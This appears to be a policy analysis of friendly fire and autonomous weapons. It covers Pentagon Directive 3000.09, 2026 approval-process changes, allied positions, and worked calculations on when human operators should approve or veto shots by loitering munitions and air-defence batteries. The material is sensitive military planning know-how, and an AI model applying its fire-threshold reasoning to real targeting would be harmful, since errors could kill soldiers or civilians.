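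The exemption for non-kinetic force probably covers some automatic jammers. Jamming can contribute to friendly fire too, as it did in the loss of Ukraine's Switchblade 600.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. There is no public example of reviewers rejecting or changing a weapon because it might attack friendly forces, although such a case could easily be secret.

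The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and a law for fiscal year 2026 requires notification of any waiver. An annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons is also due through 2029. The committees may therefore know about waivers that have not been made public.

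### A loitering munition loses its link

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to find enemy armoured vehicles in a four-kilometre square. This type of drone circles while it searches, then dives onto its target, and this one can search for 40 minutes. Ten minutes in, jamming cuts its link. At the same moment, friendly vehicles five kilometres away head towards the square at 20 km/h, reaching it 15 minutes later.

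A semi-autonomous munition that loses its link to the operator before the operator has selected a target must not attack anything. If the operator has already selected a target, the munition may continue towards it without the link. Friendly vehicles are then at risk mainly if they come close to the target or if the munition misidentifies them as the target.

An autonomous munition may select a target by itself. The directive requires it to stay within limits of time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A munition with no communications link can't get that input, so it would have to end the attack.

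But when the friendly vehicles arrive, the munition is still operating within its limits, because it is inside the square and has 15 minutes left. The commander did not intend to attack friendly vehicles, but that intention protects them only if someone has turned it into a condition the munition can check, such as a live link or a confirmed update on friendly positions.

A permission that expires would be less restrictive than stopping as soon as the link fails. Let d be the distance from the square to the nearest friendly troops and v the fastest speed at which they could approach. The longest safe permission is then

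T = d / v

If the nearest friendly vehicles are five kilometres away and drive at 20 km/h, T is 15 minutes. While the link works, the operator keeps renewing the permission. If the link fails, the munition searches for at most another 15 minutes and stops by the time the first friendly vehicle arrives. If position reports can be three minutes old, the permission should last only 12 minutes. If the vehicles could drive at 60 km/h, it should last five minutes even with perfect reports.

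With the 12-minute version, the commander loses 18 of the munition's 40 minutes of searching. The directive does not specify whether that loss is justified. Under the directive, commanders and designers set the limits, and reviewers must judge whether they are adequate.

Another solution, which needs no link to the munition, is for the headquarters to close the square to friendly troops until the munition's flight time runs out, as it would for artillery. In this example the vehicles would wait outside for 15 minutes. This works only if the drone unit has told them about the square, and the directive has no specific rule about notifying neighbouring units. It does require combatant commanders, the senior regional and functional commanders, to include autonomous weapons in their mission planning, and such a notice belongs in that planning.

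Senior Pentagon officials would have to approve this munition before it was fielded, because it searches for targets by itself and is not defending a base or a vehicle. The tests would have to include realistic enemy countermeasures, such as jamming. The directive does not specifically require a test in which friendly vehicles drive into the search area after the link fails, but reviewers should ask for one.

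### The revision that was due in September 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon had apparently not announced a new version, so the 2023 text remained the latest publicly known version. No waiver had been publicly reported either.

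The rules may have changed without public notice. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. Bloomberg, which saw the unpublished document, reported that it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The document also includes new material on reducing harm to civilians, but Bloomberg did not mention anything comparable on fratricide.

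The presidential memorandum calls for adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It refers to protecting American troops and minimising harm to civilians, but does not mention friendly fire.

A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including both attacks by autonomous weapons and attacks that result from AI targeting recommendations. He also warned that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident involving an ally, hoping the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. The enemy would only need to make a weapon attack the wrong people once. His concern about the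 90-day deadline is fair, but a short deadline does not show that the new rules will be weaker.

### Faster approvals in 2026

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Defense Department's second name since September 2025, issued an AI strategy that changed the approval process more directly. The strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery and is not set by law, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In an official account from the US Air Force's Air University, Hegseth described barriers to testing and evaluation as "operational risks".

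Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, so the board's power may extend to it, but the public descriptions do not settle this. Requests for a waiver under the directive go to the deputy secretary, and Hegseth's team for removing barriers can also take problems to the deputy secretary. Congress would have to be told about a waiver under the directive, but it might not be told about a waiver of another testing rule, even if that rule would have revealed the same fault.

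Counter-drone weapons also got faster approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September that stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use, unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers must accept existing test results from other services and agencies, and can give temporary approval when testing suggests a low or manageable risk. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the guidance in November.

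Counting delay as a risk is sensible because Tower 22 had no weapon that could shoot down a drone, and a slow approval process can leave other bases in the same position. The shared reviews are more of a problem for friendly drones. If a counter-drone gun mislabels one friendly drone in 100, it will do so about once every 50 days at a base with two friendly flights a day, and twice a day at a base with 200. The number of accidents could therefore be very different even though the gun and its use are the same. The memo would allow a new review if officials treat the extra flights as a material change, but that protection depends on someone checking how many friendly drones there are.

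The Pentagon says the memo does not change the rules on when crews may use these weapons. The laser crews in Texas, for example, would still need to know about nearby government drones.

Hegseth also plans a new military command for autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the command should reach a first working capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems and "deliver persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". The mission description does not include preventing fratricide, but a single command could help by giving the services' drones compatible identification equipment. The services did not coordinate well on Mode 5 identification equipment.

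A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This would let operators report faults early, but the command would be responsible for identifying reasons to delay drones while under pressure to field them quickly. The Army also wants autonomous "fires" (artillery and missiles) by fiscal year 2028. Software for those weapons will have to apply the boundaries and fire-control lines from the old manuals.

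KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

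Those principles come from a 2021 memo, and the GAO's review director pointed out that they are guidance, not binding rules. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable percentage, and some were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February. Weapons that go through senior review face a stricter rule, because Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring system before they are fielded. Monitoring is needed because a weapon that worked well in an empty desert may become dangerous when an ally's vehicles arrive.

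### Calls for new definitions

In July 2026 Noah Tan argued for more precise terms in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. His main example concerns the "specific target group" that an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select. In it, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks thought to belong to the formation.

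Tan is mainly concerned with the law of war and who would be responsible for a violation, but the example is just as useful for fratricide. A lone tank behind some trees is harder to distinguish from friendly forces than a compact formation in enemy territory, especially if both sides use the same model. A friendly tank travelling at 30 km/h could also have driven ten kilometres in those 20 minutes. A clearer definition could require the drones to keep tracking the original tanks or prompt the operator again.

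Tan also notes that policy can make a weapon less autonomous than its technology allows. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Removing that step could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without any new hardware, and the operator would no longer have that chance to stop a mistaken attack on friendly forces.

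*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and treats the whole kill chain as a weapon system. This has some merit, because the radar or computer that mislabels a friendly jet may not be the one that guides the missile. A House committee's defence bill for 2027 would similarly extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Planning software that leaves a friendly unit off the map can cause fratricide even if the weapon and its operator follow the plan exactly.

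### NATO, Britain and Australia

American allies use similar language about human involvement. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, compares several versions. NATO's 2021 AI principles, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. British policy of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", and the country's wider framework refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Australia did not join them, and The Cove describes Australia's position as permissive and in line with those of the United States and Britain.

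These phrases specify the human's role without naming the people it should protect. The American documents differ in whom they mention.

| Document | Friendly forces | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Older US field manuals | Fratricide named, with specific measures | Sometimes counted as victims |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Covered as "non-targets", not named | Covered as "non-targets" and collateral damage |
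| NSPM-11 (2026) | Protection of troops, but not friendly fire | Named |
| Joint targeting doctrine (2026), as Bloomberg describes it | No fratricide measures mentioned | New material on reducing harm |
| NATO and British phrases on human involvement | Not named | Not named |

The law of war has shaped much of the international debate about autonomous weapons, which probably explains the debate's focus on civilians. That law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from military targets, but it gives soldiers little protection from their own side's mistakes. A weapon that occasionally destroys friendly tanks could therefore pass a legal review, even though the army using it would have good reason to reject it.

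NATO has dealt with friendly fire more directly through equipment, as when its members committed to Mode 5. But allies with the same equipment can still have different rules on when to fire. An American commander can order American crews to hold fire, but an allied crew in the same airspace may be under a different headquarters, as the frigate Hessen was in the Red Sea. Before an autonomous weapon is launched, allies would have to agree on whose boundaries it follows and who can order it to stop.

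## Human involvement as a capability and as a safeguard

The two main reasons to keep people involved with unmanned weapons are capability and safety. As a capability, human involvement can improve or reduce military performance, because a person brings knowledge and flexibility but needs training, a radio link and time to think. As a safeguard, a person helps prevent unwanted attacks, which requires giving up some speed.

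Whether a force sees human involvement as a capability or as a safeguard affects what it measures. If an office counts targets destroyed per operator, it will look for ways to manage with fewer operators. One that counts attacks on its own side will want to know how many more there would have been without the operators, which is usually unknown.

### The operator in the American roadmaps

The Pentagon has published a series of long-range plans for unmanned systems. The 2005 plan recommended using machines for dull, dirty or dangerous missions, according to *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph (Deveraux, 2026). Boredom does not degrade a machine's performance, and no crew dies if the enemy shoots it down. *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an early drone roadmap that listed officials' reluctance to let a machine release weapons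 among the obstacles to its vision. If human involvement is treated as a safeguard, that reluctance would count as a precaution.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* states that drones could not yet reliably identify and locate military targets in real time. It presents this as a limit on striking the enemy, but it can also lead a drone to attack a friendly vehicle. According to DefenceTalk, a Pentagon official said at the time that greater autonomy would open "additional mission areas", such as attacks on enemy air defences.

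The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* says that unmanned systems still involve "a high degree of human interaction". The passage is about making systems affordable over their lifetimes, so it seems to treat human interaction as a cost, though it does not call it a fault.

C4ISRNET's *New military drone roadmap ambivalent on killer robots* (2018) describes the Department of Defense's roadmap for 2017 to 2042 as more about managing the flying robots the military already has than imagining new ones. The roadmap envisions unmanned systems that "compress the warfighters' decision-making process" while reducing the risk to human life.

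In the roadmap described in Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018), the operator is partly a bottleneck. Drones need radio spectrum to communicate with their operators, but enemies can jam it and commercial users want more of it. Decisions are also expected to eventually become faster than human reaction time. The operator is also a partner, with robotic "wingmen" accompanying crewed aircraft in the medium term and swarms supporting soldiers later.

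The roadmap presents human involvement as a safeguard in its discussion of trust. It calls preserving human authority and accountability "paramount" because AI cannot yet reason about ethics across the range of situations that soldiers face. It also warns that commanders and operators will not use autonomous systems unless they trust them enough. Human authority is therefore both a safeguard, because it limits what the machines do, and a capability, because it makes people willing to use them.

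The section on armed systems gives a future armed machine the job of preventing fratricide, though it does not use that word. The machine would identify and track targets, rank threats, follow the positions of friendly forces and ensure their safety, leaving the operator free to concentrate on the threat and the decision to attack. This reverses the usual safety framing, because the machine protects friendly forces and the person approves the attack. The operator would also be poorly placed to catch a misidentification after taking little part in identifying the target.

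The Department of the Navy's *DON Strategic Roadmap for Unmanned Systems* likewise presents teams of people and machines as a new capability. *Widespread Integration* (Tuttle, 2018) lists the gains the Navy expected, including lower manpower and operating costs, less risk to personnel and a faster decision cycle. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also emphasizes pace, calling for "wartime speed".

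### The capability argument

The argument for judging human involvement by military performance runs roughly as follows:

1. Speed and numbers often decide fights.
2. People slow machines down and limit how many a force can use.
3. A force should therefore use people only where they improve the result.

The first premise holds best in missile defence. CNA gives the example of supersonic sea-skimming missiles, which leave so little time that automatic identification improves the defence. Speed matters less when soldiers can wait. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan did more of its work before a fight, for example by studying normal activity in an area. Civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness, and in some settings effectiveness increased. But a war against insurgents is weak evidence about a battle between two armies with drones.

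If each drone needs one operator at all times, keeping 100 drones in the air around the clock takes 300 operators working eight-hour shifts. If one operator supervises ten drones, it takes only 30, but each drone gets an average of six minutes of attention per hour. But operators can also save time. An operator who has just heard that two jets are coming home may identify in seconds a track that the software would leave as "unknown".

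In the 1980s the US Navy developed an autonomous Tomahawk anti-ship missile that could fly to an area where an enemy ship might be and search for it by radar, but the United States never fired it at an enemy. Deveraux quotes Paul Scharre's explanation that commanders hesitate to fire an expensive munition without a clear target, and that the target-recognition software was fairly simple. These reasons, more than slow operators, kept early autonomous weapons from spreading. Cheap drones weaken the first reason but not the second. Even a fast weapon is a weak capability if commanders do not trust it to find the right target.

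The conclusion depends on what counts as a result. Suppose a drone swarm destroys 100 enemy vehicles and ten friendly ones when it attacks without approval, but 80 enemy vehicles and one friendly one when operators approve each attack. Let w be the number of enemy vehicles that would make up for the loss of one friendly vehicle. Attacking without approval gives the better result only if

100 − 10w > 80 − w

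which means that w must be less than about 2.2. A force that counts only destroyed enemy vehicles has in effect set w at zero.

### The safety argument

The argument for a human barrier has a similar form:

1. Machines will sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. People can notice some of these failures.
3. A force should therefore keep a person able to stop the machine.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, expects autonomous weapons to be less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, lists hacking, spoofing and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the dangers. Swarms may also behave in ways that emerge only when many drones act together.

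The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Operators often miss mistakes or make their own, but CNA describes one attack that people did stop. In February 2010, the crew of an American Predator drone in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, watched three vehicles for several hours and took them for an enemy force. Analysts watching the same video elsewhere told the crew that children were present, but this information did not reach the troops on the ground. Helicopters attacked with missiles and rockets, then stopped when their pilots saw people in brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women. By then the first vehicles had been hit and there were 23 civilian casualties, but the pilots' intervention may have prevented more.

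The conclusion does not follow from the first two premises alone. A person who can stop a mistaken attack can also stop a necessary one, so it matters which happens more often. A safeguard that exists only in name can also lead a force to accept a risk it would otherwise refuse. Deveraux argues that automatic missile defences are uncontroversial partly because observers believe people meaningfully oversee them. But the AI analysts Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen point out that these systems may act too quickly for anyone to question them.

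### One air-defence battery in two situations

Consider a battery whose crew can choose between automatic fire and manual fire, in which a person approves each shot. Let F be the number of friendly aircraft the computer labels hostile and M the number of real missiles. Under manual control, the crew saves a share c of the friendly aircraft but also loses a share d of the missile shots, either by deciding too late or by wrongly holding fire. Lf and Lm are the losses from hitting a friend and letting a missile through. If every interceptor hits, manual fire gives the better result when

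F × c × Lf > M × d × Lm

or equivalently

d < (F × c × Lf) / (M × Lm)

In the quiet case, which uses the earlier example based on Iraq, 41 friendly aircraft are mislabelled and nine real missiles arrive over 30 days. In the mass attack, 30 missiles and two mislabelled friendly jets arrive within a minute. In both cases, the crew catches 90 percent of the errors, each jet carries two people, and each missile would kill 20.

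| | Few enemies, many friends | Mass missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 days | One minute |
| Friendly aircraft labelled hostile | 41 | 2 |
| Real missiles | 9 | 30 |
| Share of missile shots that manual control can lose before automatic fire is better | 41% | 0.6% |

In the quiet case, the crew can make mistakes fairly often and still do more good than harm. It receives fewer than two hostile labels a day and can usually concentrate on each one. The Defense Science Board's call for more operator control of Patriot fits this situation. Viewing human involvement as a capability also supports operator control here, as long as friendly jets count as military assets.

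In the mass attack, a crew that needs ten seconds per track can examine only six of the 32 tracks in the minute. At least 24 of the 30 missiles get through, killing 480 people. Automatic fire stops all 30 missiles but shoots down both friendly jets, killing four people. Even someone mainly concerned with safety should choose automatic fire in this case.

The crew could instead let the battery fire automatically and veto particular shots. Suppose both jets and four of the missiles show some sign of being friendly, and the software flags these six tracks. A crew that vetoes 90 percent of the shots at the jets saves 3.6 people on average. But wrongly vetoing just one of the four missile shots leads to 20 deaths, so vetoing saves lives overall only if the crew wrongly stops fewer than about one in 22 of these shots. A veto therefore needs good independent evidence, such as a confirmed position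 report, and not just a vague suspicion.

The crew can do more good by choosing when the battery is in automatic mode. If each of the nine missiles required ten minutes of automatic fire, the battery would need to be in that mode for only 90 of the 43,200 minutes in thirty days, or about 0.2 percent of the time. If the computer's mistakes were spread evenly over the month, there would be less than a one in ten chance that any of the 41 jets appeared during those minutes. The crew could examine jets that appeared at other times by hand.

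This estimate is optimistic, because friendly fighters often take off when missiles or drones are approaching. The crew also needs enough warning to switch modes and has to remember to switch back. But the estimate shows that a person can prevent many accidents even if they are too slow to judge every shot.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* argues for strict human control but acknowledges that some defensive systems must react faster than a person can follow. It suggests that the display could colour incoming objects according to how closely they resemble known projectiles. This might help a crew pick the few tracks that deserve a second look, but the profiles would have to be narrow enough that the display does not colour a friendly jet as a clear match for a missile.

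### Where the framings agree and where they part

Fratricide destroys combat power as well as lives. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, so a safety failure deprived the coalition of a capability. Allies may also stop sharing airspace or bases with a force whose weapons have attacked them. An assessment of capability should therefore count friendly losses, and one of safety should also count the people who die when a defence fails to fire.

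The framings still differ on the burden of proof. If human involvement is mainly a drawback, the operator should be removed unless there is evidence that the operator helps, whereas if it is mainly a safeguard, the operator should stay until there is evidence that the machine is safe without one. Both kinds of evidence are hard to get when mistakes are rare, so whether the operator stays will often depend on which default is chosen.

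Scattered errors and a rare fault shared by every drone count equally in a calculation of average performance if they cause the same number of attacks on friendly forces over time, but an army might not recover if all its drones attacked it at once. A person who can shut down the whole swarm is therefore more useful against a shared fault than against scattered errors, provided that the shutdown command does not depend on the same faulty software or link.

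### Judging weapons by their results

Larry Lewis, who wrote the CNA study, thinks the international debate pays too much attention to who fires the weapon. He proposes comparing how often autonomous and other weapons carry out unintended attacks. He still considers human judgment essential, but thinks much of it belongs earlier, when people plan, place weapons, share information and study the area.

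Lewis also cites a comparison of drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan. The drones had good cameras and precise weapons, and their operators were under no personal threat, yet their rate of incidents with civilian casualties was ten times that of crewed aircraft. Lewis blames the wider targeting process, including a complicated chain of command and poor exchange of information, and thinks confidence in the drones' technology also made forces less careful. Because these drones had human pilots, the comparison is evidence that a person at the controls is not enough to prevent such incidents. It does not show that autonomous drones would have done better, and Lewis limits the finding to that period and setting.

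Lewis draws a related lesson from self-driving cars. An early study found them five times more likely than ordinary cars to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. They followed the traffic rules but could not anticipate other drivers' mistakes. A weapon can likewise follow its rules and still hit a friendly unit that has crossed a boundary by mistake. Lewis therefore wants precautions beyond the legal minimum that together form a "safety net".

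Comparing rates of friendly fire is more useful than asking whether a person was "in the loop", but a fair comparison is difficult. If a force uses autonomous weapons over open sea and crewed aircraft to support troops under fire, the autonomous weapons will probably have the lower rate even if they are worse at telling friend from enemy. Friendly fire is also rare, so a short record without accidents is only weak evidence that a weapon is safe.

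Nobody has any results before a weapon is first used. Lewis suggests starting in easier settings and moving to harder ones after learning from experience. His examples of easier settings include air defence, where weapons seldom meet civilians or can easily identify them. He notes that air defence still carries a risk of fratricide, as Patriot showed. A setting where civilians are easier to protect may therefore be dangerous for friendly pilots, so the trials would need to rank settings by difficulty separately for each group.

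### Human judgment before launch

Brennan Deveraux agrees with Lewis that the debate concentrates too much on the last moments of an attack. People design an autonomous weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, so in his view a human is always in the loop. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to specify what they must do before launch, under four headings:

- **Certification.** Trained specialists who know how the weapon works and fails help plan its use.
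- **Authority.** Orders specify which commanders may launch it, with more controversial weapons reserved for higher headquarters.
- **Restrictions.** Planners set the area, duration, flight paths and types of target for each mission.
- **Accountability.** Units report and investigate unintended attacks, perhaps in a shared database like the one for aviation accidents.

Limiting the area a weapon searches can keep most friendly vehicles out of its reach. In 2003, the US Army fired artillery shells in Iraq that released small munitions on parachutes. These scanned an area about 150 metres across for vehicles and chose what to hit. The decision about where to fire the shell had already excluded almost every friendly vehicle. LOCAAS, the flying weapon that the Pentagon declined to field, was designed to search an area about 9,000 times larger. Deciding where to send it would have excluded far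 fewer friendly vehicles, so it would have relied more on its software to avoid hitting them.

Deveraux expects the first new autonomous weapons to operate far from friendly forces, but in one of his scenarios a cloud of small drones protects a unit by flying into enemy aircraft and drones while an operator watches on a tablet. He acknowledges that the drones might struggle to distinguish friends from enemies. If the unit came under heavy attack, the commander could let the operator stop supervising and join the fight. That may be the best use of a soldier if the unit would otherwise be overrun, but it removes the supervisor when reinforcements, medical helicopters and other friendly aircraft are most likely to arrive.

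Treating human involvement as a capability helps explain this choice. Deveraux accepts lower certainty about targets when a position is about to fall, because not firing has become more harmful. This is consistent with the firing threshold, but that threshold applies to a single track. It does not justify using the weapon without checking whether the rescue helicopters are in its area.

Amoroso and Tamburrini object more generally to relying on decisions made at the planning stage, an approach the Dutch government has advocated as the "wider loop". It may work for targets that planners already know, but it gives much less protection when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity, because conditions can change after launch. The problem is worse with loitering weapons, since a plan that was sound at launch may be wrong an hour later.

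Deveraux could reply that time limits, return instructions and restricted areas are meant to handle such changes. That is a good reply when planners know how quickly friendly forces could arrive. It is less persuasive alongside his proposal to define the loop so broadly that no weapon can be outside human control. Under that definition, weapons with careful and careless plans are equally "controlled", and people would need another word for that difference, which matters to friendly troops.

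### Teams of people and machines

Scharre uses the centaur, half human and half horse, as an image for combining human judgment with a machine's speed and precision. Deveraux doubts that this describes missile defence well, because operators may accept the machine's output without question and may have no time to do anything else. This objection is strongest for automatic mode during a raid. During the long quiet periods, the crew has time to exercise judgment, if its training encourages it.

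The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke propose a different image, the minotaur, which has an animal's head on a human body. They expect AI to increasingly direct people, because it is arguably already better at the mental tasks that matter most in fighting. They also claim that giving AI some battlefield command functions would help prevent friendly fire.

A machine might avoid some of the mistakes that people make. It can keep track of hundreds of friendly units at once, and it does not become frightened, tired or eager to fire. People often see what they expect to see. CNA describes American soldiers in Kunar, Afghanistan, who had been attacked every day for a week. In May 2011 they mistook four girls cutting grass with sickles on a ridge for fighters with a weapon and attacked, killing one. At talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, one observer worried that a machine would fail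 to notice that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. CNA points out that soldiers in Afghanistan had made this mistake several times.

Human mistakes do not show that machines would make fewer. Software might also mistake a sickle for a rifle, and a missing position report would hide a friendly unit from an AI commander as much as from a human one. Good performance in planning or in games is weak evidence that a weapon could recognise an ally's new vehicle in smoke. To show that machines make fewer mistakes, a study would have to compare them with people who have the same information and meet the same mixture of friends and enemies.

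A more modest proposal is to let the operator choose the target but have software block the shot if the target's position matches that of a friendly unit. Suppose people attack five in 10,000 friendly vehicles by mistake and the software stops 80 percent of those attacks. Only one in 10,000 friendly vehicles would then be attacked. The software needs no authority to start an attack, so a fault in it cannot by itself cause a fratricide, although it could block a shot that friendly troops urgently need. The proposal defines a clearer role for the 2017 roadmap's idea of a machine that watches over friendly forces, and leaves the operator responsible for identifying the enemy.

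### Legal and moral grounds for control

Some arguments for human control do not depend on whether it reduces mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini give people three roles. The first, taken from Scharre, is a fail-safe who prevents a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack. The second is someone who can be held accountable for an attack. The third is a moral agent who makes the decisions that affect people's lives, because in their view a machine cannot recognise the humanity of those it attacks. This last argument covers enemy soldiers, so it presumably covers friendly ones too.

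They do not demand the same control over every weapon. Their five levels run from full human choice to none:

| Level | What the person does | Where they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Generally |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | Generally |
| 3 | Approves a target that software has selected | Targets planned in advance, or places without civilians |
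| 4 | Supervises and can abort | Defence of occupied sites or vehicles |
| 5 | Sets the mission but takes no further part | Nowhere |

They would allow the third and fourth levels only as exceptions that states had agreed on. Their rules would also account for whether friendly forces are nearby, which many legal proposals leave out.

The examples for the fourth level include Phalanx, the automatic gun that hit the USS Missouri in 1991. The exception therefore has the same weakness as the one in the American directive, which normally exempts Patriot from senior review. Limiting the exception to times when a ship or base is actually under attack would reduce the danger and still let it defend itself.

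The ICRC bases its legal argument on the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Commanders must judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, for as long as the weapon is active and wherever it can attack. The ICRC considers this possible only within strict limits. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest by target, area, duration and number of attacks. The treaty would also require effective supervision and a way to intervene or switch the weapon off. The ICRC's paper mentions the ethical concerns but does not cover them in its legal analysis.

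According to the ICRC, almost all current autonomous weapons already have a human supervisor who can intervene, and most operate where there are no civilians. The proposed limits on area and time would protect friendly troops as well. Limiting weapons to places without civilians would not necessarily protect them, since a stretch of front line that civilians have fled may be full of soldiers from both sides. To protect its own troops, an army would have to add their movements to the conditions a commander checks before launch.

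The legal case for human control is weaker for fratricide than for attacks on civilians, because the main rules concern whom a force may attack among its enemies and the civilians around them. The argument from accountability applies to fratricide more readily than the legal one does. The family of a pilot killed by friendly fire may want someone to explain the decision, and an investigation can correct a fault only if there is a record of who decided what. But accountability does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander can be answerable for choosing automatic mode, and an operator who had two seconds to veto a shot may be blamed for a decision they had too little time to make.

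The argument from moral agency conflicts most sharply with Lewis, who cites the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. They see no moral dilemma in using an autonomous weapon if it endangers noncombatants less than human soldiers would. Suppose a machine acting alone would attack one friendly soldier in 10,000, while a machine that waits for human approval would attack two, because the delay leads to confused fighting at close range. Judged by results, the machine should act alone. Someone who thinks that only a person may decide to kill would still require approval, and would have to accept that one more friendly soldier in 10,000 would be attacked. Soldiers might reasonably want a say in that choice, because the additional person attacked would be one of them.
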